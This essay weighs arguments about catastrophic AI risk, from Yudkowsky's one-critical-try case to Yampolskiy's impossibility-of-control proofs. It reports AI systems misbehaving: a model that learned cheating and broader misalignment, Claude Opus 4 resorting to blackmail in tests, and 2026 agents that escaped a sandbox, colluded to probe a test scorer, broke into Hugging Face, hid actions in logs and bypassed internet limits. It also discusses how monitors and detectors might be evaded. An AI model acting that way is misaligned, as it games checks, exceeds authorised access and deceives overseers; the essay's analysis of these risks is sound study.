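Ordinary safety training on chat-style conversations made this model behave well in chat-style tests, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. This is close to what Yudkowsky predicted when he wrote about local patches. More varied safety training worked better, and so did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. With that instruction, the model cheated as much as before, but its wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The model had apparently been learning that it was the sort of system that breaks rules, and it stopped learning this once cheating was allowed.

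Yudkowsky and Soares read such results as signs of a model's underlying drives. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* they argue that a system that really wants to help and a system with stranger drives will behave alike in typical cases, so the edge cases matter most. They list episodes in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and wrote computer worms during testing. A more hopeful reader will note that researchers found these problems before they did serious harm, learned something about the causes, and in the Anthropic experiment removed most of the damage by changing a few sentences of instructions.

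The experiments are good evidence for the early steps of the argument. Rewarding behaviour can change a system's apparent motives in ways its developers did not choose, and good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. The experiments are weaker evidence of how often this happens when developers are trying to avoid it, since the researchers in both cases looked for the problem and set up the conditions for it. The evidence is mixed on the later claim that abilities carry over further than alignment. The cheating model kept its coding skills in settings where its safety training had failed, as Yudkowsky would expect, but broader training and a change of wording repaired much of that failure.

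The most important step in the argument concerns systems that could take over the world, and none of these models could have. Researchers can tell a weak model that it has a chance to escape and watch what it does, but a more capable model might recognise the test. Even if it didn't, the escape would not be a real option. A pessimist and an optimist could accept every result above and still disagree widely about what a superintelligence would do, because neither has observed one.

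## Why the first serious failure is expected to be the last

Engineers have made most dangerous technologies safe by building bad versions, seeing how they failed and fixing them. Early aeroplanes killed many pilots before engineers built safer ones. Training may tend to give AI systems the wrong goals, but Yudkowsky thinks people would solve alignment in the same way if they could survive the failures. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that "practically all of the real lethality" comes from having to get things right on the first critical try.

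Suppose any given plan for building a superintelligence has a 5 per cent chance of working. With only one try, people have a 5 per cent chance of surviving. If they could survive each failure and try a new plan, the chance of at least one success in n tries would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 51 per cent after 14 tries and over 99 per cent after 100, even if nobody learns anything from the failures. So someone could agree with Yudkowsky about how unlikely any one plan is to work and still be optimistic because they expect more tries.

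### Before and after

The 2025 book describes a gap between "before", when AI systems are too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when they could. Engineers can test their ideas only on the weaker systems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, quotes the passage in his review of the book.

Yudkowsky gives several examples of systems past the critical threshold. One can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it hacks. Another is very good at manipulating people and can communicate with them. Neither has to be released to the public, so a company could make the first critical try during an internal test. The company might not realize it had done so because, as Adler points out, nobody knows exactly where the threshold is.

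Yudkowsky accepts that researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems but doubts that they can learn enough, partly because he expects some problems to appear only in stronger ones. Suppose researchers learn to read a medium-strength system's thoughts and find that it is planning to kill them. They now know not to run it, but not how to build a stronger system without such plans. If they train the system until the detector stops finding these plans, the system may have stopped making them, or it may be making them in a form the detector misses.

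One obvious safeguard is to watch the first dangerous system closely and switch it off at the first sign of trouble. Adler replies that this plan would itself have to work on the first try that matters, though he says he is torn about this. The reply is correct, but catching an escape attempt may be much easier than instilling the right goals, and a company can rehearse it with weaker systems, so the first try could have better odds of success even though it would still be critical.

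### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that refusing to build AI capable of destroying the world isn't enough, because somebody else will build it. He supposes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He says an agreement among the biggest developers would only delay this unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped everywhere.

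The number of developers matters even if each of them is fairly careful. If six developers each build a superintelligence and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so safely, the chance that all six succeed is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. With 20 developers, it is 12 per cent. These figures assume that each developer's chance is independent of the others'. They are too low if later developers copy a design that worked, but one careless developer could still cause a failure.

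This is why Yudkowsky says the first safe system must stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He calls this a pivotal act. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and chose it because it would take slightly more power than a pivotal act requires. He says every real candidate he knows of is too politically unacceptable to discuss.

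He thinks no weak system could stop all dangerous AI projects. If people could do this with their current abilities, they wouldn't need to wait for AI. They can't, because the people running those projects are about as capable and don't want to stop. The AI would therefore have to find a plan that people could not have found, and people would be unable to check all its consequences. A system that can do that is dangerous unless something in its design keeps it safe, much as a reactor core melts down unless its safeguards keep working.

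This argument assumes that power comes from insight, but people may be short of labour rather than insight. A very large number of AI systems, none much cleverer than a good engineer, might inspect chips, find security holes and check compliance with a treaty, and people could understand each piece of the work. It is unclear whether that would be enough, but the argument does not rule it out.

Paul Christiano rejects the idea of a pivotal act in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks safe AI systems could reduce the danger gradually by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up opportunities that a dangerous AI would need to grow quickly. He also considers the politics of a pivotal act poisonous, because a company powerful enough to shut down the world's computers could dictate terms to every government, and governments would see it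 as a threat to their existence. Christiano thought ordinary political restrictions on AI would be historically unusual, but much more likely than Yudkowsky considered survival overall.

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were asking governments, rather than the first safe AI system, to stop others from building dangerous AI. Their book calls for a treaty that would monitor the most powerful chips and limit the publication of research that makes AI more efficient. If that is feasible, developers would have more time to build a safe system, but they would still have only one try.

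### Probes, reactors and hackers

Chapter 10 of the book, "A Cursed Problem", supports the one-try argument by comparing alignment with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Each comparison illustrates a different way engineering can be hard.

A space probe is the closest match for the gap. Engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars, and once the craft enters the atmosphere they can't bring it back to fix it. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999. But as Adler notes, a space agency can try again after spending a few years and hundreds of millions of dollars. Some first tries also succeed, as NASA's first Mars landing attempt did with Viking 1 in 1976, although none of the Soviet Union's earlier landers lasted more than a couple of minutes on the surface. This record is a good reason to expect trouble, but the failure rate is far below 95 per cent.

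Nuclear reactors show how fast a self-reinforcing process can run away. A reactor's power depends on how many further fissions each fission causes, on average. At exactly 1, the power stays steady. At 1.01, it grows about 21,000-fold in a thousand generations, and a generation can take less than a thousandth of a second. Operators can control the reaction only because a small share of the neutrons, about 0.65 per cent in uranium fuel, arrive seconds late. Below about 1.0065, the reaction needs these late neutrons to grow, which slows it down. An AI that speeds up AI research might reinforce itself in a similar way.

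The comparison is most useful for showing why theory matters. Enrico Fermi's team started the world's first reactor in Chicago in 1942, and it worked safely on the first try because they had measured and calculated this number beforehand. AI developers have no such number. But nobody has shown that AI research has a threshold as sharp as a reactor's, and Christiano thinks AI systems will get better at improving themselves gradually.

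Unlike engineers landing a probe on Mars, those who secure computers face an intelligent opponent who searches for the weakest part of their system. *AI safety mindset* argues that designing a superhuman AI that does not become an adversary is hard in a similar way, because a system smarter than its engineers may find ways of reaching its goal that they never considered. Almost all large programs have flaws that attackers eventually find. Boaz Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, gives the typesetting program TeX as an example of a complex program that is nearly free of bugs. TeX is an unusual case because its author stopped adding features in 1990 and has only fixed errors since, which is not how AI companies work.

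But the comparison with computer security also assumes the most, because it treats the AI like a hacker, and the two sides disagree about whether an AI would want to escape. If training gives it roughly the right motives, ordinary flaws matter much less.

### Gradual progress and early failures

Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he denies that this prevents them from learning from experiments and failures beforehand, and he accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims. Researchers already have small models of alignment failure and can test whether their methods work on them. But nothing forces them to use the results, since a company can build profitable AI without solving alignment. Christiano therefore thinks that having only one critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less.

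Christiano expects abilities to rise gradually. Yudkowsky's scenarios often feature an AI that suddenly invents a decisive technology. Christiano replies that before then, slightly weaker AIs will already have transformed research, or killed people by less dramatic means. He argues that developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, so gradient descent works against a system that hides its abilities. He also argues that alignment doesn't have to hold across one huge jump in ability, because training can continue as the system improves.

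The pessimists can accept most of this and still expect a jump at the end. Yudkowsky cites AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. One commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes gradual, predictable improvement that ends in a jump to superintelligence. On this view, the hard part is stopping at a system that can do research by itself but is not yet much more capable than people. Go suits this kind of rapid learning because a computer can play millions of games without waiting on the outside world. But Christiano also sees no strong barrier near human level. He expected that, once AI had a large impact, the world would take years to become unrecognisable, with a real chance that it would take only months.

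Gradual progress doesn't guarantee safety either. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, imagines each AI helping to build and align the next. He thinks misalignment would probably grow or shrink over time rather than stay level. If each generation had 90 per cent of the misalignment of the one before, about a third would remain after ten generations. At 110 per cent, there would be 2.6 times the original amount. The two cases would look nearly the same in the first generation or two. Barak is optimistic that developers can make misalignment shrink through investment and careful work, without new discoveries, but he says this remains to be seen.

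Yudkowsky guesses that half of the problems will stay hidden until after AI systems learn to deceive their makers. Christiano replies that the number of hidden problems hardly matters. If people fail to solve deception, they die anyway, and if they solve it, they can study the remaining problems because the AI is no longer hiding them. His argument works for problems that deception conceals, but not for those that arise because an AI gets its first real chance to take over, since even an honest system may not know how it would respond.

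The same distinction limits the argument about gradient descent. Training that rewards impressive work will bring out what a system can do, but not necessarily what it would do if nobody could stop it. Early systems could fail in many harmless ways without showing how they would act in that situation.

Christiano also expects AI systems that can double the speed of AI research to greatly speed up alignment research. He thinks people could check the systems' ideas, because in nearly every field checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Yudkowsky thinks people could not check the answers that matter. A mathematician can verify a proof without being able to discover it, but no experiment on a weak system can fully verify that an alignment method will work on a superintelligence. Much of the dispute is about how far good evidence from weak systems applies to superintelligent ones.

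### Whether a near miss would help

A gradual path should produce warning shots, serious but survivable incidents that could prompt people to act. For example, an AI might try to take over too early and fail. If such a warning had an even chance of ending the race to superintelligence, it would halve the risk in cases where it occurred. That alone is hard to reconcile with near-certain doom. Italy's closure of its nuclear power stations after Chernobyl offers some precedent.

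*Will there be warning shots?*, another page of the supplement, answers "Maybe". Yudkowsky and Soares expect any clear disaster to come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence, because a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt. People could easily draw the wrong lesson from such a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say they needed to build better AI quickly for defence. Smaller incidents might teach people nothing, because each would be only a little worse than the last.

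Their example of a good response is Apollo 1. A fire killed its three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967, and NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe. They understood the rest of the spacecraft well enough to fix it, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon did so. When a chatbot flatters a user into a delusion, its developers can't trace the fault to a particular part, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. This is roughly how most developers worked in 2025, though in the Anthropic experiment on cheating, researchers found a likely cause and removed most of the damage by addressing it.

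These researchers are no more hopeful about politics. Covid might have led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, whether or not a laboratory caused the pandemic, but such research continued with few restrictions. Christiano largely agrees with them. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very high stakes, and Covid lowered his confidence. He also agrees that there may be no clear alarm before AI poses a serious risk of extinction.

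*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), which supports MIRI's call for a halt, examines likely warnings in more detail. It finds that an AI-assisted pandemic would be horrifying but would make a poor warning, because investigators might never prove that AI was involved, and people would want AI to help fight it. After cyberattacks, people remember the disruption to their own lives. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, with little lasting effect on public opinion elsewhere. In 2021 an attack on the Colonial Pipeline company caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the United States, although the hackers never reached the pipeline's control systems.

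These are reasons to doubt that a warning would be enough, but they give weaker support to the claim that it would almost certainly fail, especially if an AI had visibly tried to seize power by itself. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that shocks can produce drastic policy when politicians have a plan ready, as with the American invasion of Iraq after the September 11 attacks. They want governments to have a plan ready for AI.

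### The break-in at Hugging Face

Both sides could test their views against events in 2026. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its agents (AI systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own) could break into software. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* explains that about a third of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and that OpenAI had trained the agents to keep trying. Some agents looked for ways to cheat, escaped their isolated test environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

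In August, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to get information for the group, and some tried to disguise their actions in their own logs.

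Barak published his essay days before the break-in became public. He argued that current models fail in "bounded" ways, by misreading a task or pursuing it too eagerly, rather than by secretly working towards some unrelated goal. The attack fits that description fairly well, since the agents were trying to pass a test. He also argued that AI systems can therefore safely monitor each other, because they would have no common agenda to collude over. The agents' cooperation makes that look less safe, though they were working on similar tasks and nobody had asked any of them to act as a monitor.

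The companies' first response looked like the one the pessimists had predicted. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported in late July that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in Washington to push for a speedy release of the model involved. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the attack had gone on for days without OpenAI noticing. The chip-maker Nvidia responded to the danger by spreading more AI, which may be sensible. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) reported that Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share defensive AI tools, partly because Hugging Face had been unable to use leading American models to defend itself and had turned to Chinese ones.

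The later response went further. OpenAI announced changes to its research systems, testing and monitoring, which Platformer called the least the company could do (*The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, 2026). In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It also said it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into real organisations during tests, said it had paused some riskier training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

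OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September. On 20 September, another of its agents got round limits on internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). A week later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

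Politicians and company leaders were split. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Altman agreed with him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* called an open letter a welcome landmark that put the leading companies and campaigners for a pause partly on the same side. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, but on 29 September he signed an accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, described in the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force. The United States and China agreed to open a channel to discuss AI incidents. In early October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence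 Force".

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight conditions that an incident must meet to prompt an effective response. The July break-in easily meets some of them.

| Condition | What it requires | The July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event happens | Met |
| Timely | People still have time to act | Probably met |
| Visceral | People feel its effects | Weak; nobody went without fuel or electricity |
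| Sudden | It creates a single moment of alarm | Mostly met, though smaller incidents surrounded it |
| Unexpected | It surprises people who were not worried | Met for many, because of the scale of the cooperation |
| Attribution | People see that AI caused it | Met |
| Backlash | People want to restrain AI development | Split between calls to slow down and calls for AI defences |
| Response availability | A policy is ready and has advocates | Partly met; MIRI's leaders had drafted a treaty, but governments chose milder steps |

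Christiano and others who expect gradual progress can fairly say that the failure came early, at a survivable level, and in a form that outsiders could study in detail. It also changed what companies did. A year earlier, Yudkowsky and Soares had described the world's response to warning signs as more or less a "collective shrug". That description no longer fits a company that has shelved a major release, and what happened in 2026 refutes any claim that warnings will not change behaviour at all.

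The pessimists claim that behaviour will not change enough, and they have evidence for this too. OpenAI resumed its largest planned run about six weeks after the attack, and within another month an agent had got past its controls again. No government has stopped anyone from building a superintelligence. The pauses followed an attack by systems that could not have killed everyone, so they show that companies can react to a failure they survive, which is consistent with the one-try argument. OpenAI says it will resume training when it is confident that it has additional safeguards, a decision the voluntary accord leaves to the company.

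## Arguments that control is impossible in principle

Yampolskiy thinks that no safeguard on a superintelligence can work for ever, so additional safeguards of the kind OpenAI has promised would not reassure him. He told The Great Simplification (2026), a podcast, that he had worked on the problem for almost a decade before reaching this conclusion. He compares safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would have to be a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however much it improves itself and whoever attacks it. He wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence but would allow narrow systems that are superhuman at one job, such as curing a particular disease.

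He argues that a less intelligent agent cannot fully predict, explain or verify a more intelligent one, and that safety has to last indefinitely. If he is right, the textbook from the future that Yudkowsky imagines could not exist.

### What control would mean

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, complains that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, although computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they invest in it. He defines the problem as how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He then describes four kinds of control, using a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

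- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the motorway.
- Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at the gym because it thinks the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Yampolskiy argues that people cannot have both complete safety and complete control over an AI. His proof for explicit control, where the AI follows orders literally, is a paradox in which someone orders it to disobey. If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. At the other extreme, an AI might act on what people would want if they were much wiser. He objects that those wiser people would have different values from ours, so the AI would be serving them instead of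 us.

The paradox is valid, but it proves very little. A car that stopped whenever its passenger asked, but ignored the order "Disobey!", would be under control in every way the passenger cares about. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of such theorems, notes that the proof covers any sufficiently complex agent, including a human, yet people hire each other all the time. Yampolskiy answers that humans have roughly equal power, so a group can restrain any one of them, but it could not restrain something a million times smarter. This is reasonable, but it depends on the gap in power, not on the paradox.

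People could also lose control of AI and survive. Yampolskiy compares people living under a friendly superintelligence to babies, who do not control their parents but are much better off with them. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he described futures in which people are safe but decide nothing, like animals in a zoo. Yudkowsky would count those futures as successes because somebody survives. Even a proof that people cannot stay in control would therefore not show how likely extinction is.

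### Predicting something smarter

Yampolskiy's 2024 book is called *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. The 2020 paper includes a short proof that a superintelligence is unpredictable. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

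This rules out only perfect prediction of every decision. Someone who always loses to a chess program can't predict its moves, but can predict that it will win and that it will never move a bishop like a knight. The prediction about the bishop comes from knowing how the program works and requires no skill at chess. Yampolskiy accepts that people can still make better-than-random predictions. To keep a system safe, people mainly need to predict that it won't kill anyone, whatever else it does.

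His argument about testing is better. Testers can check that an AI that schedules flights never picks one that leaves after the date the traveller needs to arrive, but nobody knows in advance what to check when an AI invents new physics. This argument is close to Yudkowsky's worry about plans that people could not have found themselves. It makes testing look very hard, but it doesn't show that no useful test exists.

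Yampolskiy makes a similarly strict claim about explanation, that for some decisions no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible to humans. This is plausible for a large neural network, since a complete account might involve billions of numbers. But his claim doesn't rule out partial explanations, which might still reveal that a system is planning to deceive its operators.

Yampolskiy also draws on control theory, the mathematics of how to steer machines. Under a theorem by Conant and Ashby, the simplest of the most successful regulators of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy argues that people cannot model a superintelligence and so cannot control it. But the theorem concerns the best possible regulator. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable without modeling every air current, and people might likewise be able to control a superintelligence with much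 less than a complete model of it.

### Questions no program can always answer

The best-established impossibility results come from computer science. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that the halting problem is undecidable, which means that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If a perfect checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running for ever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stopping otherwise. The checker would be wrong about that program, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

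In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way, such as printing the word "hello" or harming people, and others don't, no procedure can sort all programs correctly into the two groups.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to AI. They imagine an ideal safety system that examines a program and its input, blocks the program if it would harm humans, and otherwise lets it run. They show that such a system would solve the halting problem:

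1. Take any program T, and suppose we want to know whether it stops.
2. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then harms people.
3. The new program harms people only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the second step.
4. Ask the safety system whether the new program is harmful. Its answer also says whether T stops.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible. They assume that it could run any program and would take the state of the whole world as input. Under those assumptions, they argue, no procedure can always determine whether it would cause harm, because none can always determine whether a program will halt.

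The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that must work on every program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at the University of Cambridge, made this objection a month after the paper appeared. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that developers need to check particular programs, and can write them in ways that make checking easier. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable, and engineers have proved that an operating system does what its designers specified.

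Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated some of this. They say such proofs work only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. CSER answers that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out any program, but people have reasons for the ones they choose.

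Another way around the theorem is to drop the requirement that the system let every harmless program run. A more cautious checker could approve only programs it can prove harmless and block the rest. It would never approve a harmful program, but it would inevitably block some harmless ones. Developers would lose some usefulness in exchange for safety, and nobody knows how much they would lose with advanced AI.

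The paper's conclusion is also milder than its title. According to the paper, in the best case people would have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. This rules out a guarantee of safety, but an arbitrarily small risk is far below a 99 per cent chance of extinction.

One of the paper's examples has since had an encouraging result. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes as many symbols as possible before stopping, given a fixed number of internal states. No general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, mathematicians had not settled the five-state case. The best known machine stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and in 2024 an online collaboration proved that no five-state machine could do better. They solved this case of an undecidable problem by studying the machines directly. But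 the best machine had been known since 1989, and it is far simpler than any modern AI system.

CSER accepts that a program may be predictable in principle but too complicated to predict in practice. Engineers can verify an operating system because they can write down exactly what it should do. Nobody has a precise definition of "does not harm humans", and nobody wrote the billions of numbers in a neural network by hand. Those problems seem more serious than Rice's theorem, but they might be solvable.

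### Yampolskiy's reply

Yampolskiy agrees that the containment proof covers only arbitrary programs and that developers could in theory design a particular AI to be safe, but he doubts that they will. He gives safety-minded researchers about a 1 per cent chance of building the first AGI, because a leading machine-learning conference might have 10,000 attendees, with perhaps 100 at its safety workshop. If these researchers were ten times as productive as everyone else, he reasons, their chance would rise to 10 ÷ (10 + 99), or about 9 per cent, leaving a 91 per cent chance of facing what amounts to an arbitrary AI.

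This is a poor way to estimate the number. Only a handful of companies can afford to build the most advanced systems, and their choices matter much more than who attends a workshop. An engineer who has never attended one may still use safety methods others developed. Builders who neglect safety still choose their AI's training data and test its behavior, so the result is not a random program.

A stronger version of the reply would rely on how developers train neural networks. Yampolskiy quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, as saying that people would have roughly no chance of controlling a superintelligent machine from outer space. Russell adds that some ways of building AI, such as simulated evolution, would leave people in a similar position because they guarantee that nobody understands the result. Training by gradient descent also produces programs nobody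 wrote, although developers have more influence over the training process than they would over a machine from space.

Either version turns a claim about what is impossible into a forecast about what developers will do. Better methods or stricter laws could change that forecast. The forecast is also far too optimistic to explain Yampolskiy's figure of 99.99 per cent. If safety-minded researchers have a 9 per cent chance of building the first AGI, a total chance of success of one in 10,000 means their design has less than about one chance in 900 of working. He thinks it so unlikely to work mainly because it would have to keep working for ever.

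### Endless exposure

Yampolskiy's "Fundamental Thesis of Security" is that every security system eventually fails. If yours hasn't failed, he writes, "just wait longer." Fridman asked him for the probability that superintelligence would destroy civilisation, and suggested a timeframe of a hundred years. Yampolskiy replied that avoiding this would mean writing the most complex software ever, on the first try, with no bugs for a century or more. He thought people could keep up with AI systems for a while, but that the gap in intelligence would eventually be too large. Defenders also have to protect everything, because an attacker needs only one weakness.

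As Fridman pointed out, "no bugs" is too strict a requirement, since most bugs don't kill anyone. Yampolskiy answered that the damage from a failure grows with what a system can do. His argument still works if we count only fatal failures. If the chance of a fatal failure in any given year is p, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, so any constant risk, however small, eventually makes failure almost certain. With a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of survival is about 37 per cent after 100 years and under 1 per cent after 500. With a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, it is about 90 per cent after 100 years but falls below 1 per cent after about 4,600.

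However, the risk need not be constant. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every decade. The yearly risks then add up to 10 per cent in the first decade, 5 per cent in the second and so on, and never total more than 20 per cent. The chance of survival levels off near 82 per cent and hardly falls after the first century.

The risk also has to fall fast enough. Suppose the chance of failure in year n is 1/(100 + n). The risk starts at about 1 per cent and falls towards zero, but the chance of surviving n years is 100/(100 + n), which also falls towards zero. In general, people have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total.

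| Years | Survival if the risk stays at 1% a year | Survival if the risk in year n is 1/(100 + n) | Survival if the risk halves every decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 50% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 17% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9% | 82% |

So the conclusion depends on how the yearly risk changes. It might fall quickly if developers fix the faults they find, or if safe AI systems help guard against unsafe ones. A system with the right goals would also have a reason to keep them when it rewrites itself. Yampolskiy expects the opposite. In a 2024 quotation that opens *designing for perpetual control*, he says that AI, unlike static software, keeps learning and rewriting its code, and that every new version has to be as safe as the last. If each version is also harder to understand, the risk could rise.

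Yampolskiy doesn't prove that it will. His 2020 paper quotes Yudkowsky on what a real impossibility proof would have to establish. It could, for example, show that an AI cannot rewrite itself many times while keeping a "bounded low cumulative failure probability". The scenario in which the risk halves every decade has that property, since its total risk never passes a fixed limit. None of Yampolskiy's proofs rules out a superintelligence with that property.

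The argument is also too broad if it sets no deadline. Nuclear war or asteroids would eventually cause human extinction too, if either carried a constant risk of it. A disaster can be almost certain at some point in the next million years while people still have a very good chance of surviving this century.

The same arithmetic would apply to the permanent ban Yampolskiy wants. He told The Great Simplification that not building superintelligence is easy, because "you don't have to do anything." But a ban has to hold every year, everywhere, while computers improve. If each year brings a 1 per cent chance that somebody breaks it and builds a superintelligence, the ban has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. Governments might catch an illegal project before it succeeds, so a ban could well be safer than relying on control. But to show this, Yampolskiy would have to compare how the two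 risks change over time.

### Small errors and strong optimisation

Another reason to think control is impossible is that a superintelligence might turn the slightest error in its values into a disaster. *P(doom|AGI) is high*, a 2023 forum post that cites Yampolskiy, argues that alignment must be perfect in the limit of superintelligence because doom can get through "the tiniest crack". It acknowledges that the impossibility of alignment is far from a consensus view.

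In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) formalise this idea. In their basic model, people and an AI each give every possible state of the world a value from 0 to 1. Training cannot make the two sets of values identical, but it guarantees that they differ in no more than a certain share of cases, which is better than anything real developers have. The AI then optimises the world by making the states it values most increasingly likely. Its values count as catastrophic if unlimited optimisation, by any method, would push the expected value for humans down to the lowest possible level.

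One of the paper's examples is an AI that controls two railway switches. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to only one train turning, depending on which train it is, and 0 to both turning, because they would crash. The AI agrees about the first three outcomes but gives the crash a value of 1. One common model of optimisation multiplies each outcome's starting probability by eᵏᵍ, where g is the outcome's value to the AI and k is the AI's optimising power, and then scales the results to add up to 1. If all four outcomes start out equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25 per cent when k is 0, 31 per cent when k is 1, 70 per cent when k is 10, and over 99 per cent when k is 50. The AI's values are the same throughout, but they add little to the risk of a crash when its optimising power is low.

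Cross and colleagues prove that one wrong value is enough for catastrophe in any finite world where, by human standards, some states are better than others and none has the maximum score of 1. They also prove a stronger result for a continuous world, where states blend into each other: however strict the limit on disagreement with human values, some catastrophic set of values satisfies it. The proof starts with human values and adds a spike at the worst possible state, so that the AI ranks that state highest. The spike can always be made thin enough to stay within the limit.

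A third version of the model gives the AI all the concerns people have but lets it weigh them differently. A restaurant's AI might care about both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. With the wrong weights, it could serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. This version is a little less bleak because the AI always improves one thing when it can do so without making another worse. The worst possible outcome can occur only if the available trade-offs have a rather unnatural shape.

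Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that catastrophic values can pass the test, not that training is likely to produce them. They call the spike in their proof "not particularly natural", and expect that the most natural values to pass a strict test would be well aligned. Calculating a probability of catastrophe, or supporting an estimate near 100 per cent, would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible set of values, which is still unknown. They suggest starting from the tendency of machine learning to favour simple solutions, but the answer would depend on how one measures simplicity.

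They also suggest building systems that optimise less. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the best-rated fraction of its options instead of always taking the top one. Suppose an AI has a million plans to choose from and mistakenly gives its highest rating to the only disastrous one. An ordinary optimiser would choose that plan every time, while a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 per cent would choose it once in 10,000 decisions on average. Over 10,000 independent decisions of this kind, however, the chance of avoiding disaster is only 37 per cent. The developers would still have to find and correct the mistaken rating before the system had made too many choices.

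## How lack of progress lowers the estimate

Whether developers find mistakes like these in time depends on how fast alignment research progresses, and Yudkowsky thinks it is barely progressing. He grants that people could probably solve alignment with a century and unlimited retries, so his near-zero estimate depends partly on how little he expects researchers to get done in the years they have.

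### Yudkowsky's charges against the field

Section C, the last section of *AGI Ruin*, turns from the technical argument to the people doing the work. Yudkowsky says the companies trying to build AGI put less effort into looking for flaws than engineers do for an ordinary bridge. Their immediate incentive is to get today's systems working, which they can do without solving the harder problems that come later.

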